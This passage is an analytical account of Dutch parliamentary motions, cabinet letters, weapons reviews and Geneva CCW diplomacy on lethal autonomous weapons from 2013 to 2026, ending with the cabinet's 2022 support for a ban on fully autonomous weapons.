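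This is a good argument against controlling the technology itself, because an inspector can count drums of a chemical more easily than copies of a program. It is weaker against a rule on what armed forces may deploy, because such a rule would not restrict civilian software. The CCW, for example, has a protocol on blinding lasers even though lasers have many civilian uses. The claim that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist is true only of fully autonomous ones, since the cabinet's own working definition covered some existing weapons.

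SP members suggested that states had banned mines and biological and chemical weapons partly because these weapons lacked meaningful human control. The ministers replied that states had banned them because of their effects, such as unnecessary suffering or an inability to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. For mines, the two explanations overlap, because a mine is indiscriminate as a result of nobody deciding whom it will hit when it explodes.

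The SP also asked whether landmines and cluster munitions had once passed national weapons reviews and, if so, how reliable such reviews were. The ministers confirmed that both had passed. They explained that the weapons were still legal at the time and that states banned them later mainly because some countries had used them widely in unlawful ways. A review establishes whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, so it cannot guarantee that they will. To limit the risk of unlawful use, the Dutch procedure can make approval conditional on troops following specific rules for the weapon. The ministers added that society may later change its moral judgment of a weapon and prohibit it. The history of landmines supports the SP's doubts, because it shows that case-by-case review can approve a type of weapon that many states later regret.

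### A negotiating mandate for Geneva

After the April 2016 expert meeting in Geneva, nearly all CCW members supported setting up a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons, and only China and Russia openly expressed reservations. The ministers told the Tweede Kamer that most members, including the Netherlands, wanted the group to discuss the subject but not negotiate restrictions such as an additional protocol. Twelve countries, including Mexico, Egypt and Pakistan, considered additional restrictions necessary, as did most NGOs.

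On 24 November 2016, shortly before the CCW's fifth review conference, Grashoff (2016), in *Motie van het lid Grashoff*, asked the cabinet to change its position and seek a mandate for negotiations on "restrictions on" the production and use of autonomous weapons. Five days later, Grashoff (2016), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Grashoff*, replaced "restrictions on" with "the control of".

The new wording was softer. It replaced "restrictive measures", the term the ministers had used for what they opposed, with "control" (*beheersing*), the usual Dutch word in arms control, which can include lighter measures such as reporting or export rules. Grashoff also no longer mentioned a moratorium, and he based the request on the cabinet's own standard by calling weapons without meaningful human control undesirable. But he kept the demand for negotiations, which remained the main difference with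 the cabinet.

### The Koopmans motion

The Tweede Kamer later took up the subject more broadly. Its foreign affairs committee held a round table on drones and killer robots on 21 January 2019. Three months later, Sven Koopmans of the governing VVD proposed a motion on new weapons during a debate on the INF treaty, an agreement between the United States and Russia on medium-range missiles. Both countries had announced that they would abandon the treaty.

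In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) observed that new technology was leading to weapons that are cheaper and easier to make and could cause death and destruction on an unprecedented scale. They regarded these as weapons of mass destruction that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover. They called on the government to take a leading role, with like-minded countries, in seeking the broadest and most far-reaching treaty possible, or other binding international rules, to control the production, deployment, spread and use of "new potential weapons of mass destruction".

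Eight MPs from eight parties signed the motion, including Van Ojik and members of all four governing parties. The Tweede Kamer adopted it on 14 May 2019. Only Forum for Democracy (FvD) voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag* (2019). In *Breakthrough*, PAX welcomed the motion as a call for binding rules on new weapons technologies, "including autonomous weapons or killer robots".

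The text of the motion does not mention autonomous weapons, however. Whether it covers them depends on whether they are potential weapons of mass destruction. A swarm of a million armed drones might be, but a single drone that attacks one radar installation is not. Koopmans himself shared PAX's reading. When he quoted the motion in his written questions of August 2019, he added "such as drones and killer robots" (Koopmans and Blok, 2019, *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The motion's general wording probably helped unite parties that disagreed about a ban on killer robots. A December 2022 motion that explicitly asked for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons failed (Tweede Kamer, 2022, *Stemming motie Autonome wapens*).

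The last column of the table gives the cabinet's policy at the time, which may differ from the formal advice a minister gave members before the vote.

| Motion | Request | Result | Parties in favour | Cabinet policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Ojik, 14 November 2013 | Moratorium on fully autonomous robot weapons | Rejected, 3 December 2013 | GroenLinks, SP, D66, ChristenUnie, PvdD, 50PLUS | Not developing autonomous weapons; no plans to do so |
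| Grashoff, 19 November 2015 | The same | Rejected, 24 November 2015 | GroenLinks, SP, PvdD, 50PLUS, Groep Kuzu/Öztürk | Understood public concern; had asked for advice |
| Grashoff, 24 November 2016, reworded 29 November | Mandate to negotiate in the CCW on control of production and use | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Preferred a mandate for discussion only |
| Koopmans and seven others, 24 April 2019 | Treaty or other binding rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction | Adopted, 14 May 2019 | All except FvD | Existing law sufficient; no ban or moratorium |

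### Blok's letters of May and September 2019

On 13 May, the day before the vote, Blok wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019) that the cabinet did not favour a ban or moratorium on the development of autonomous weapons. He referred to the response of March 2016 and repeated the objection that talks based on restrictions would harm the dialogue. But his wording was broader than that of Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, who had opposed a moratorium on *fully* autonomous weapons, because he left out "fully". He did not announce this as a change, and it may have been carelessness.

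Blok warned that rules on new technology in general could hinder useful civilian work if they were written only with future weapons in mind. He preferred separate agreements on subjects such as drones, cyber operations and autonomous weapons.

The committee then asked how the cabinet would carry out the motion. Blok replied on 20 September, in another letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019). He considered existing international law sufficient for the time being to control the production, deployment, spread and use of new potential weapons of mass destruction. In his view new technologies were also too diverse for a single treaty. He listed what the Netherlands was doing instead:

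- In the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), it worked on guidance for applying existing law. By August 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, but not on the meaning of meaningful human control, which disappointed the cabinet.
- It had helped to draft international standards for the export and use of armed drones, and it planned a conference on standards for the commercial drone industry.
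- It supported principles for responsible artificial intelligence in the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Blok noted that these were not legally binding.

These activities were relevant to the motion, but none was an attempt to obtain the treaty or binding rules it called for. The claim that existing law suffices is also more convincing for the use of weapons than for their production and spread. Blok relied on humanitarian law and human rights, which mainly limit what states do with weapons they already have, but Koopmans and his co-signatories were worried about cheap weapons spreading widely.

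In his answers to Koopmans on 25 September, Blok also questioned whether the motion applied. He was reluctant to call new technologies weapons of mass destruction, a term normally reserved for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He did not accept that autonomous weapons would by definition cause destruction on an unprecedented scale, and he argued that greater precision might reduce civilian casualties. Koopmans also asked whether the minister had taken any initiative for a treaty with other countries since the vote. Blok cited the work on interpreting existing law but named no such initiative.

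### The committee meeting of 3 October 2019

Eight days later, according to the Tweede Kamer's record, Van Ojik told Blok that it looked as if the cabinet was not going to carry out the motion, and invited him to correct that impression. Members had asked the cabinet to push for a treaty or other binding rules, but the minister's letter appeared to say that the cabinet did not want any.

Blok described the Dutch efforts on drones and the GGE's guiding principles as ways of carrying out the motion. He said that China, Iran, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had joined at most one of the three existing arrangements on exports of military goods that cover drones, and he thought the most important step was to get such countries to sign. This is a reasonable priority for drones, but it does not produce the new rules that the motion requested. When Koopmans asked whether the cabinet would bring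 proposals to the drone conference that could lead to international regulation, Blok said yes, but he wanted to sound out like-minded countries first because launching a proposal that others were certain to refuse could destroy it.

Koopmans agreed that a person must always be in the loop when forces decide to use violence. Unlike the other members present, though, he thought the debate dealt too much with what the Netherlands may do and too little with what others may do to it. He described an enormous swarm of insect-sized drones over the North Sea, with no way of knowing who had sent it. He argued that terrorists and criminals would not feel bound by a treaty, so the Netherlands might need weapons it would rather not use, such as an armed drone that shoots down a terrorist's drone.

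Belhaj of D66 feared that this reasoning would contribute to an arms race. She argued that countries that acquire such weapons for defence may later use them for attack, so the Netherlands should concentrate on stopping their development. She called for an international ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and for a national ban until there was an international one. Sadet Karabulut of the SP also supported a ban. Koopmans's point is a good reason to invest in defences, but it does not settle whether to ban the weapons, since states prohibit chemical weapons and still prepare their troops for chemical attacks.

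Blok answered that the Netherlands did want a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but not on semi-autonomous weapons such as the Goalkeeper. He gave no separate answer about a national ban.

Van Ojik had also suggested a moratorium. Since states could not agree on what meaningful human control is, he wanted to halt further development until they had resolved such questions, whether or not a ban followed. Blok replied that a moratorium was not the obvious step, because fully autonomous weapons were already illegal and the Netherlands had some semi-autonomous weapons.

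This argument was new, since in 2016 the ministers had called a moratorium unfeasible partly because nobody could say what it should cover. Blok treated the boundary as clear enough to know which weapons were illegal, even though he described it differently that afternoon than in his written answers of 25 September. The rules he relied on, proportionality and the protection of civilians, govern the use of weapons, while Van Ojik wanted to halt their development. The reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol partly cover development, but only parties to the protocol have to carry them out, and the United States is not a party.

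Van Ojik did not return to the moratorium in his second turn. At the end of the meeting, which he also chaired, he read out two promises from Blok, neither of which concerned autonomous weapons. Blok would send members the draft standards on armed drones and inform them about the drone conference.

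## What changed in Dutch defence and foreign policy?

The cabinet held to its 2016 view that existing law was sufficient until 17 June 2022, when it accepted an international ban on fully autonomous weapons as a goal of Dutch foreign policy. The defence ministry started changing earlier, and did so more gradually, mainly in its weapons reviews and research.

### Weapons reviews

In 2016 the ministers promised that the defence ministry would state explicitly, whenever it acquired a weapon system with autonomous functions, that the AIRCW had reviewed it. They also wrote that the review of an autonomous weapon must consider whether people would keep meaningful human control. In October 2018 Ank Bijleveld-Schouten, minister of Defence, described this as the committee's practice in a written exchange with Belhaj (Belhaj and Bijleveld-Schouten, 2018, *Vragen van het lid Belhaj (D66) aan de Minister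 van Defensie*). In the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), the ministers added that every system available to the armed forces on a mission, including partially autonomous ones, has gone through the review.

In their 2022 response to the second AIV and CAVV report, Wopke Hoekstra, minister of Foreign Affairs, and Kajsa Ollongren, minister of Defence, told parliament that the AIRCW was publishing its advice online, except where commercial confidentiality or operational considerations prevented it (Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*). Publishing the advice goes further than the 2016 commitment. But these general assurances do not establish whether the ministry mentioned the review in its letters to parliament about individual purchases, as it had promised.

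The committee's advice on loitering munitions gives a better idea of how it judges autonomy. These weapons circle above an area until they find a target, as the Harpy does. Ollongren summarised the advice in a debate on 5 October 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). The AIRCW distinguished three types:

- weapons that attack only when a person orders them to;
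- weapons that select and attack targets by preprogrammed criteria, while a person may still be able to stop the attack;
- weapons that select and attack targets by such criteria on their own.

The AIRCW had fewer legal and ethical objections to weapons that wait for a human order than to the other two types. It evidently thought it mattered who decides on the attack itself, as PAX and several parties had argued in 2016. This does not mean it rejected the other types, and the cabinet's 2016 standard permitted even weapons that nobody can stop. Ollongren called the advice useful and said the ministry could take it into account. She also said that the Netherlands had no weapons that met the definition of an autonomous system.

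### Research on human control

In February 2018, Van der Staaij, a member of the orthodox Protestant party SGP, put thirteen questions about killer robots to the ministers (*Vragen van het lid Van der Staaij (SGP)*, 2018). He asked whether the Dutch defence industry was involved in developing them, and how people could keep control of weapons that learn by themselves. In September, just after the European Parliament had called for international negotiations on a ban on killer robots, Belhaj asked what the ministry had done with the 2015 advice.

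Bijleveld-Schouten's answer to Belhaj consisted largely of research. To work out what meaningful human control means in practice, the ministries had funded projects at four institutions:

- TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research;
- UNIDIR;
- SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm;
- the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where the money supported a doctorate.

"Human-machine teaming", the study of how people and machines work together, was also a priority of the ministry's research agenda for 2016–2020. By 2021 TNO was studying it for the ministry, with a focus on human control and transparent decision-making. Ollongren later described a joint programme of TNO, the Dutch aerospace research institute NLR and the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. The programme also covered whether people can explain what an AI system does.

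It is hard to say how much of this followed from the advice. The ministers had already described responsible design as existing policy in 2016, and armed forces have military reasons to study teamwork between people and machines. The funding for studies of meaningful human control is more closely linked to the advice, because Bijleveld-Schouten listed it as follow-up to the report.

The research had not yet produced a finished standard for the armed forces. In October 2022 Belhaj said that applying meaningful human control was guesswork, and asked whether the forces should wait to deploy autonomous weapons until the ministry had worked out the concept. Ollongren did not commit to waiting, but answered that control must be the starting point in research and development, that the ministry must test each purchase against international law, and that personnel need training.

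### What Dutch diplomacy achieved in Geneva

The Netherlands asked for a CCW Group of Governmental Experts in 2015, and the group began work in 2017. Nearly all states were in favour by the time they set it up, so the Netherlands can claim little of the credit for the result, despite its early request.

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 partly match Dutch policy. Under one of them, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, as the ministers had argued in 2016. Dutch experts took part in the talks and submitted informal papers, but many states shared the ministers' view and every member had to accept the principles, so the match may not be due to Dutch influence. The Netherlands did not get agreement on meaningful human control, the concept it cared about most.

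The guiding principles were also not the interpretative guide that the ministers had promised to propose in April 2016. Bijleveld-Schouten did not mention the guide in her list of follow-up measures in 2018. In their 2021 report, AIV and CAVV considered the principles too vague to clarify the rules for developing, buying and using these weapons.

Dutch influence is easiest to trace in the studies the government funded. It supported a 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC on the limits of autonomy in weapons and a 2021 SIPRI sequel, and it brought findings from such research into the Geneva talks. The government also used some of this work in its own policy. Hoekstra and Ollongren cited the 2020 study to support their view that the necessary degree of human control depends on the situation.

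### The Koopmans motion after 2019

In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published in November 2019, the cabinet gave further reasons for not seeking the treaty or binding rules requested in the Koopmans motion. It argued that autonomous weapons involve such a wide range of technologies that a treaty would have to be very general and would add little to existing law. It said a treaty might also create doubt about that law by suggesting that the present rules are inadequate or by leading states to reinterpret them. It also considered a national ban on killer robots unnecessary because international law already prohibited them.

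The concern about doubt is reasonable if a treaty adds new standards to the old ones, but less convincing if states already disagree about what the old ones require. The cabinet itself was disappointed that states could not agree on human control.

Blok had promised to inform members about a conference on commercial drones. In November 2019 his ministry was still exploring options for a conference. His progress letter of 28 October 2020 to the Tweede Kamer did not mention one. He reported on other activities:

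- The ministry and the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, would hold a meeting on 11 November at which lawyers would look for gaps in the law on new weapons technology.
- Blok would speak at a German conference on arms control in Berlin.
- The Netherlands, which chaired the CCW that year, had organised an online event for the treaty's fortieth anniversary.

The chair of the CCW and the chair of its expert group on autonomous weapons are separate roles. Blok still considered existing law sufficient for the time being, but he now had lawyers examine whether it was. He also wrote that technology had changed the context since 2015 and that the cabinet would evaluate its position after the new advice.

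A year later the plan for a conference returned, this time on military uses of artificial intelligence. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Voortgang uitvoering motie Koopmans* (2021), Ben Knapen, by then minister of Foreign Affairs, announced an international conference for late 2022. He wanted governments, companies, researchers and civil society to take a concrete step towards international agreements, based on existing law, and left the final decision on the conference's aims to the next cabinet. By October 2022 the date had moved to February 2023. Hoekstra warned members that the conference would not come close to solving the problem.

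Belhaj pointed out that autonomous weapons were not on the agenda. Hoekstra was willing to see whether they could be included but made no firm promise. Three years after the vote, the motion had led to expert meetings and a planned conference, but the proposal for binding rules came from elsewhere.

### Belhaj's policy paper

In June 2021, Belhaj set out her own policy in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), a type of paper that any member of the Tweede Kamer can submit for debate. She acknowledged that the cabinet had recognised the risks but thought it lacked urgency, concrete rules for the armed forces and a clear definition of human control. She mentioned the Turkish Kargu, a small attack drone that can select targets itself and operate in a swarm. According to a UN report, forces had used it in Libya.

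She proposed that the Netherlands should:

1. work for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and bans fully autonomous weapons;
2. press other states to write Article 36 reviews into national law;
3. specify which steps in the targeting process a human must carry out;
4. give no money or support to the development of fully autonomous weapons;
5. equip autonomous weapons with a device that records data, so that investigators can find out what went wrong;
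6. tell parliament about the risks of partially autonomous weapons before a military mission.

Belhaj did not want to ban every autonomous weapon, and recognised the need for the Goalkeeper. Her legal argument for a treaty was that no rule explicitly reserves for humans the judgement of whether the expected military advantage justifies the expected civilian harm. Machines cannot yet make this judgement, but she argued that states might hand it over to them if they became capable of it. She also pointed out that weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters are already unlawful, yet states had used landmines and cluster munitions on a large scale for decades. In her view, it took separate treaties to deal with them.

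An explicit ban can add to existing law by making it harder for governments to interpret a general rule in their own favour, contrary to the cabinet's claim that it adds nothing. A ban does not bind states that refuse to join, and Belhaj recognised that the Netherlands would have to agree with its allies on how to cooperate with such states.

The ministers did not take up the proposals in June 2021, because they were waiting for the new advice. They replied that their 2016 response had already explained the human role in targeting, and that all systems the Netherlands acquires record data, though not always the same data. They placed the Netherlands with the United States, Britain and Sweden in a large middle group of countries that found existing law sufficient for the time being but wanted more guidance on it. About thirty countries wanted a ban.

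### The new advice and the Van Ginneken motion

AIV and CAVV completed their second report on 3 December 2021. They urged the government to seek an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, for instance in a new CCW protocol, and described this as the most important difference from their 2015 advice. For partially autonomous weapons, over which people can keep meaningful control, they recommended both investment and regulation. Their two main reasons were that states and armed groups had greatly increased their activity in this field and that the existing rules were not specific enough.

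Their view of the law had changed less. They still based both recommendations on meaningful human control and still regarded fully autonomous weapons as unlawful. They wanted states to write down a prohibition that they thought already followed from humanitarian law.

The Tweede Kamer's committees discussed Belhaj's paper on 13 December, as the CCW's review conference opened. In *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s*, Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues (2021) asked the cabinet to argue at the conference for a protocol or separate treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. They also wanted binding agreements with as many countries as possible on partially autonomous weapons. The signatories came from D66, the PvdA and the SP.

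Defence minister Henk Kamp advised against the motion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021). He wanted to study the advice first, and said that after eight years of talks states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. He preferred to agree on definitions and look for gaps in the law before deciding whether a treaty was necessary. He said the Netherlands was already active on partially autonomous weapons. Belhaj replied that the cabinet already opposed fully autonomous weapons, so writing the ban down was only a small step.

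Kamp's caution was understandable ten days after the report appeared, but it meant that the Netherlands would not argue for a ban at a conference held only every five years. Van Ginneken had wanted a vote the next day, but according to the Tweede Kamer's record, she then asked to postpone the vote on her motions, so members neither adopted nor rejected this one. They rejected a motion by Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the VVD that asked the cabinet to take no new position until it had responded to the advice and debated it with parliament, but adopted another of his that called for close cooperation with NATO allies.

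### The cabinet response of June 2022

Kamp had promised a response within three months, but it took more than six. Hoekstra and Ollongren, by then in office, accepted the recommendation to pursue a ban "in full". They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted to clarify the law but were not yet willing to support a ban.

| Subject | Cabinet response of March 2016 | Cabinet response of June 2022 |
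|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Sufficient | Still applies, but states should make the rules more specific |
| International ban | Considered a moratorium unfeasible; proposed no ban | Supports an explicit ban, for example in a CCW protocol |
| Fully autonomous weapon | No human control anywhere in the targeting process | No final definition; the ban should cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully |
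| Meaningful human control | Informed human decisions in the wider loop | Preserves human judgement; the necessary degree depends on the situation |
| Weapons under human control | Permitted after legal review | Permitted, with support for further international rules |

The greatest change was diplomatic. In 2016 the ministers cited the lack of agreement on definitions and the lack of support as reasons not to seek a moratorium. In 2022 states still disagreed about definitions and the need for a ban, but the cabinet supported one.

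The government attached conditions to its support for a ban, and these keep part of the earlier argument. Hoekstra and Ollongren considered it important that all states actively developing autonomous weapons join the ban. They also wanted Dutch forces to be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might use. Such research can be compatible with a ban on development, but negotiators would have to define the line between studying a weapon and developing one.

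The definition remained the hardest part. The ministers warned that a broad definition could outlaw the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, while a very narrow one could produce a ban with no practical effect. The second warning applies to the cabinet's own 2016 definition, which covered only weapons that the advisers did not expect any state to want. The new test, whether people can use a weapon lawfully, does not solve the problem by itself, because states that disagree about what the law requires will also disagree about which weapons the ban covers.

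The Harpy is difficult to classify. In their 2021 summary, AIV and CAVV described fully autonomous weapons as systems that use machine learning to interpret rules and select and attack targets, without human involvement or "without the possibility of human intervention". Nobody can intervene once a Harpy is in the air, but it follows preprogrammed rules. Ten days later Kamp gave the destruction of a distant radar installation, which is the Harpy's task, as an example of a useful task for an autonomous weapon under human control. Hoekstra and Ollongren did not say whether such a weapon would count as fully autonomous.

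The ministers also declined to define meaningful human control, because defending a ship at sea against an approaching missile calls for a different degree of control than fighting in a crowded city. They accepted the advisers' criteria as a good basis for regulation: the type of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, the circumstances, and how people and the machine interact. These criteria could settle some of the questions PAX had asked in 2016 about limits in time and space, although the ministers gave no figures.

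The cabinet accepted only part of the advice on weapons reviews. It would encourage other states to carry out reviews and share the results where possible, but it opposed compulsory publication and wanted each state to decide whether to put the duty to review weapons into national law. It would explore giving the AIRCW a basis in Dutch law.

AIV and CAVV had also suggested strict liability, under which a state is liable for damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would cover the case the 2016 response left open, in which a weapon kills the wrong people even though everyone acted with care. It would make the state liable without making any individual guilty of a crime. The ministers noted that existing law has no such rule for these weapons and promised to explore the options.

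### Debate and rejection in late 2022

In the debate of 5 October 2022, nobody disputed that fully autonomous weapons conflict with the law, but members disagreed about how to ban them. Belhaj wanted the Netherlands to start a parallel process with willing countries because years of talks in the CCW had produced no treaty. Jasper van Dijk, speaking for the SP and the PvdA, also suggested going outside the CCW if a country such as Russia blocked progress. States had made the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions this way.

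Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democratic CDA would accept a treaty only together with NATO. Peter Valstar of the VVD asked the cabinet not to speak out for a ban before consulting parliament further, and wanted rules that states could verify. He thought it inconsistent to renounce a weapon on moral grounds and then expect the Americans to defend the Netherlands with it.

Hoekstra told Belhaj that the cabinet still supported a ban, but he insisted on the CCW route. In his view, a ban makes sense only if nearly every state joins and others can check compliance. This is a strong argument about military effectiveness, since a treaty without the major powers would not restrain their forces. But requiring their participation also gives those powers much influence over whether the Netherlands achieves its goal. Van Dijk asked what he could hold the minister to, and by when. Hoekstra mentioned the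 conference on military AI and his talks with other governments, but set no deadline for a treaty.

Van Dijk and Hoekstra also disagreed about autonomous weapons aimed at people. Van Dijk cited the Red Cross's view that autonomous weapons should never target humans. Hoekstra preferred to follow the law of war, which protects civilians but allows attacks on combatants. The ban he supported was therefore narrower than the rules the Red Cross wanted.

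Belhaj made some progress on parliamentary oversight. Under Article 100 of the constitution, the cabinet informs parliament by letter in advance about certain military missions. She wanted these letters to mention partially autonomous weapons. Ollongren was sympathetic and promised to report back, but did not yet commit to the change.

Van Dijk found the ministers' answers insufficient and requested a plenary debate. He and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 then proposed a motion for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, which the Tweede Kamer rejected on 22 December 2022. The ministers had already accepted a ban as their goal, so the vote did not reverse the cabinet's policy.

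### The Dutch role from 2024 to 2026

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, chaired the Group of Governmental Experts from 2024. This made the Netherlands more prominent in the talks, but a chair has to look for common ground among all members, so his proposals were not necessarily Dutch policy.

On 21 November 2026 the conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Dutch cabinet had opposed giving the expert group a mandate to negotiate restrictions in 2016, but its 2022 policy explicitly allowed for a new protocol. The decision fits the later Dutch position, but it is difficult to attribute to Dutch diplomacy because all the other members also had to consent.
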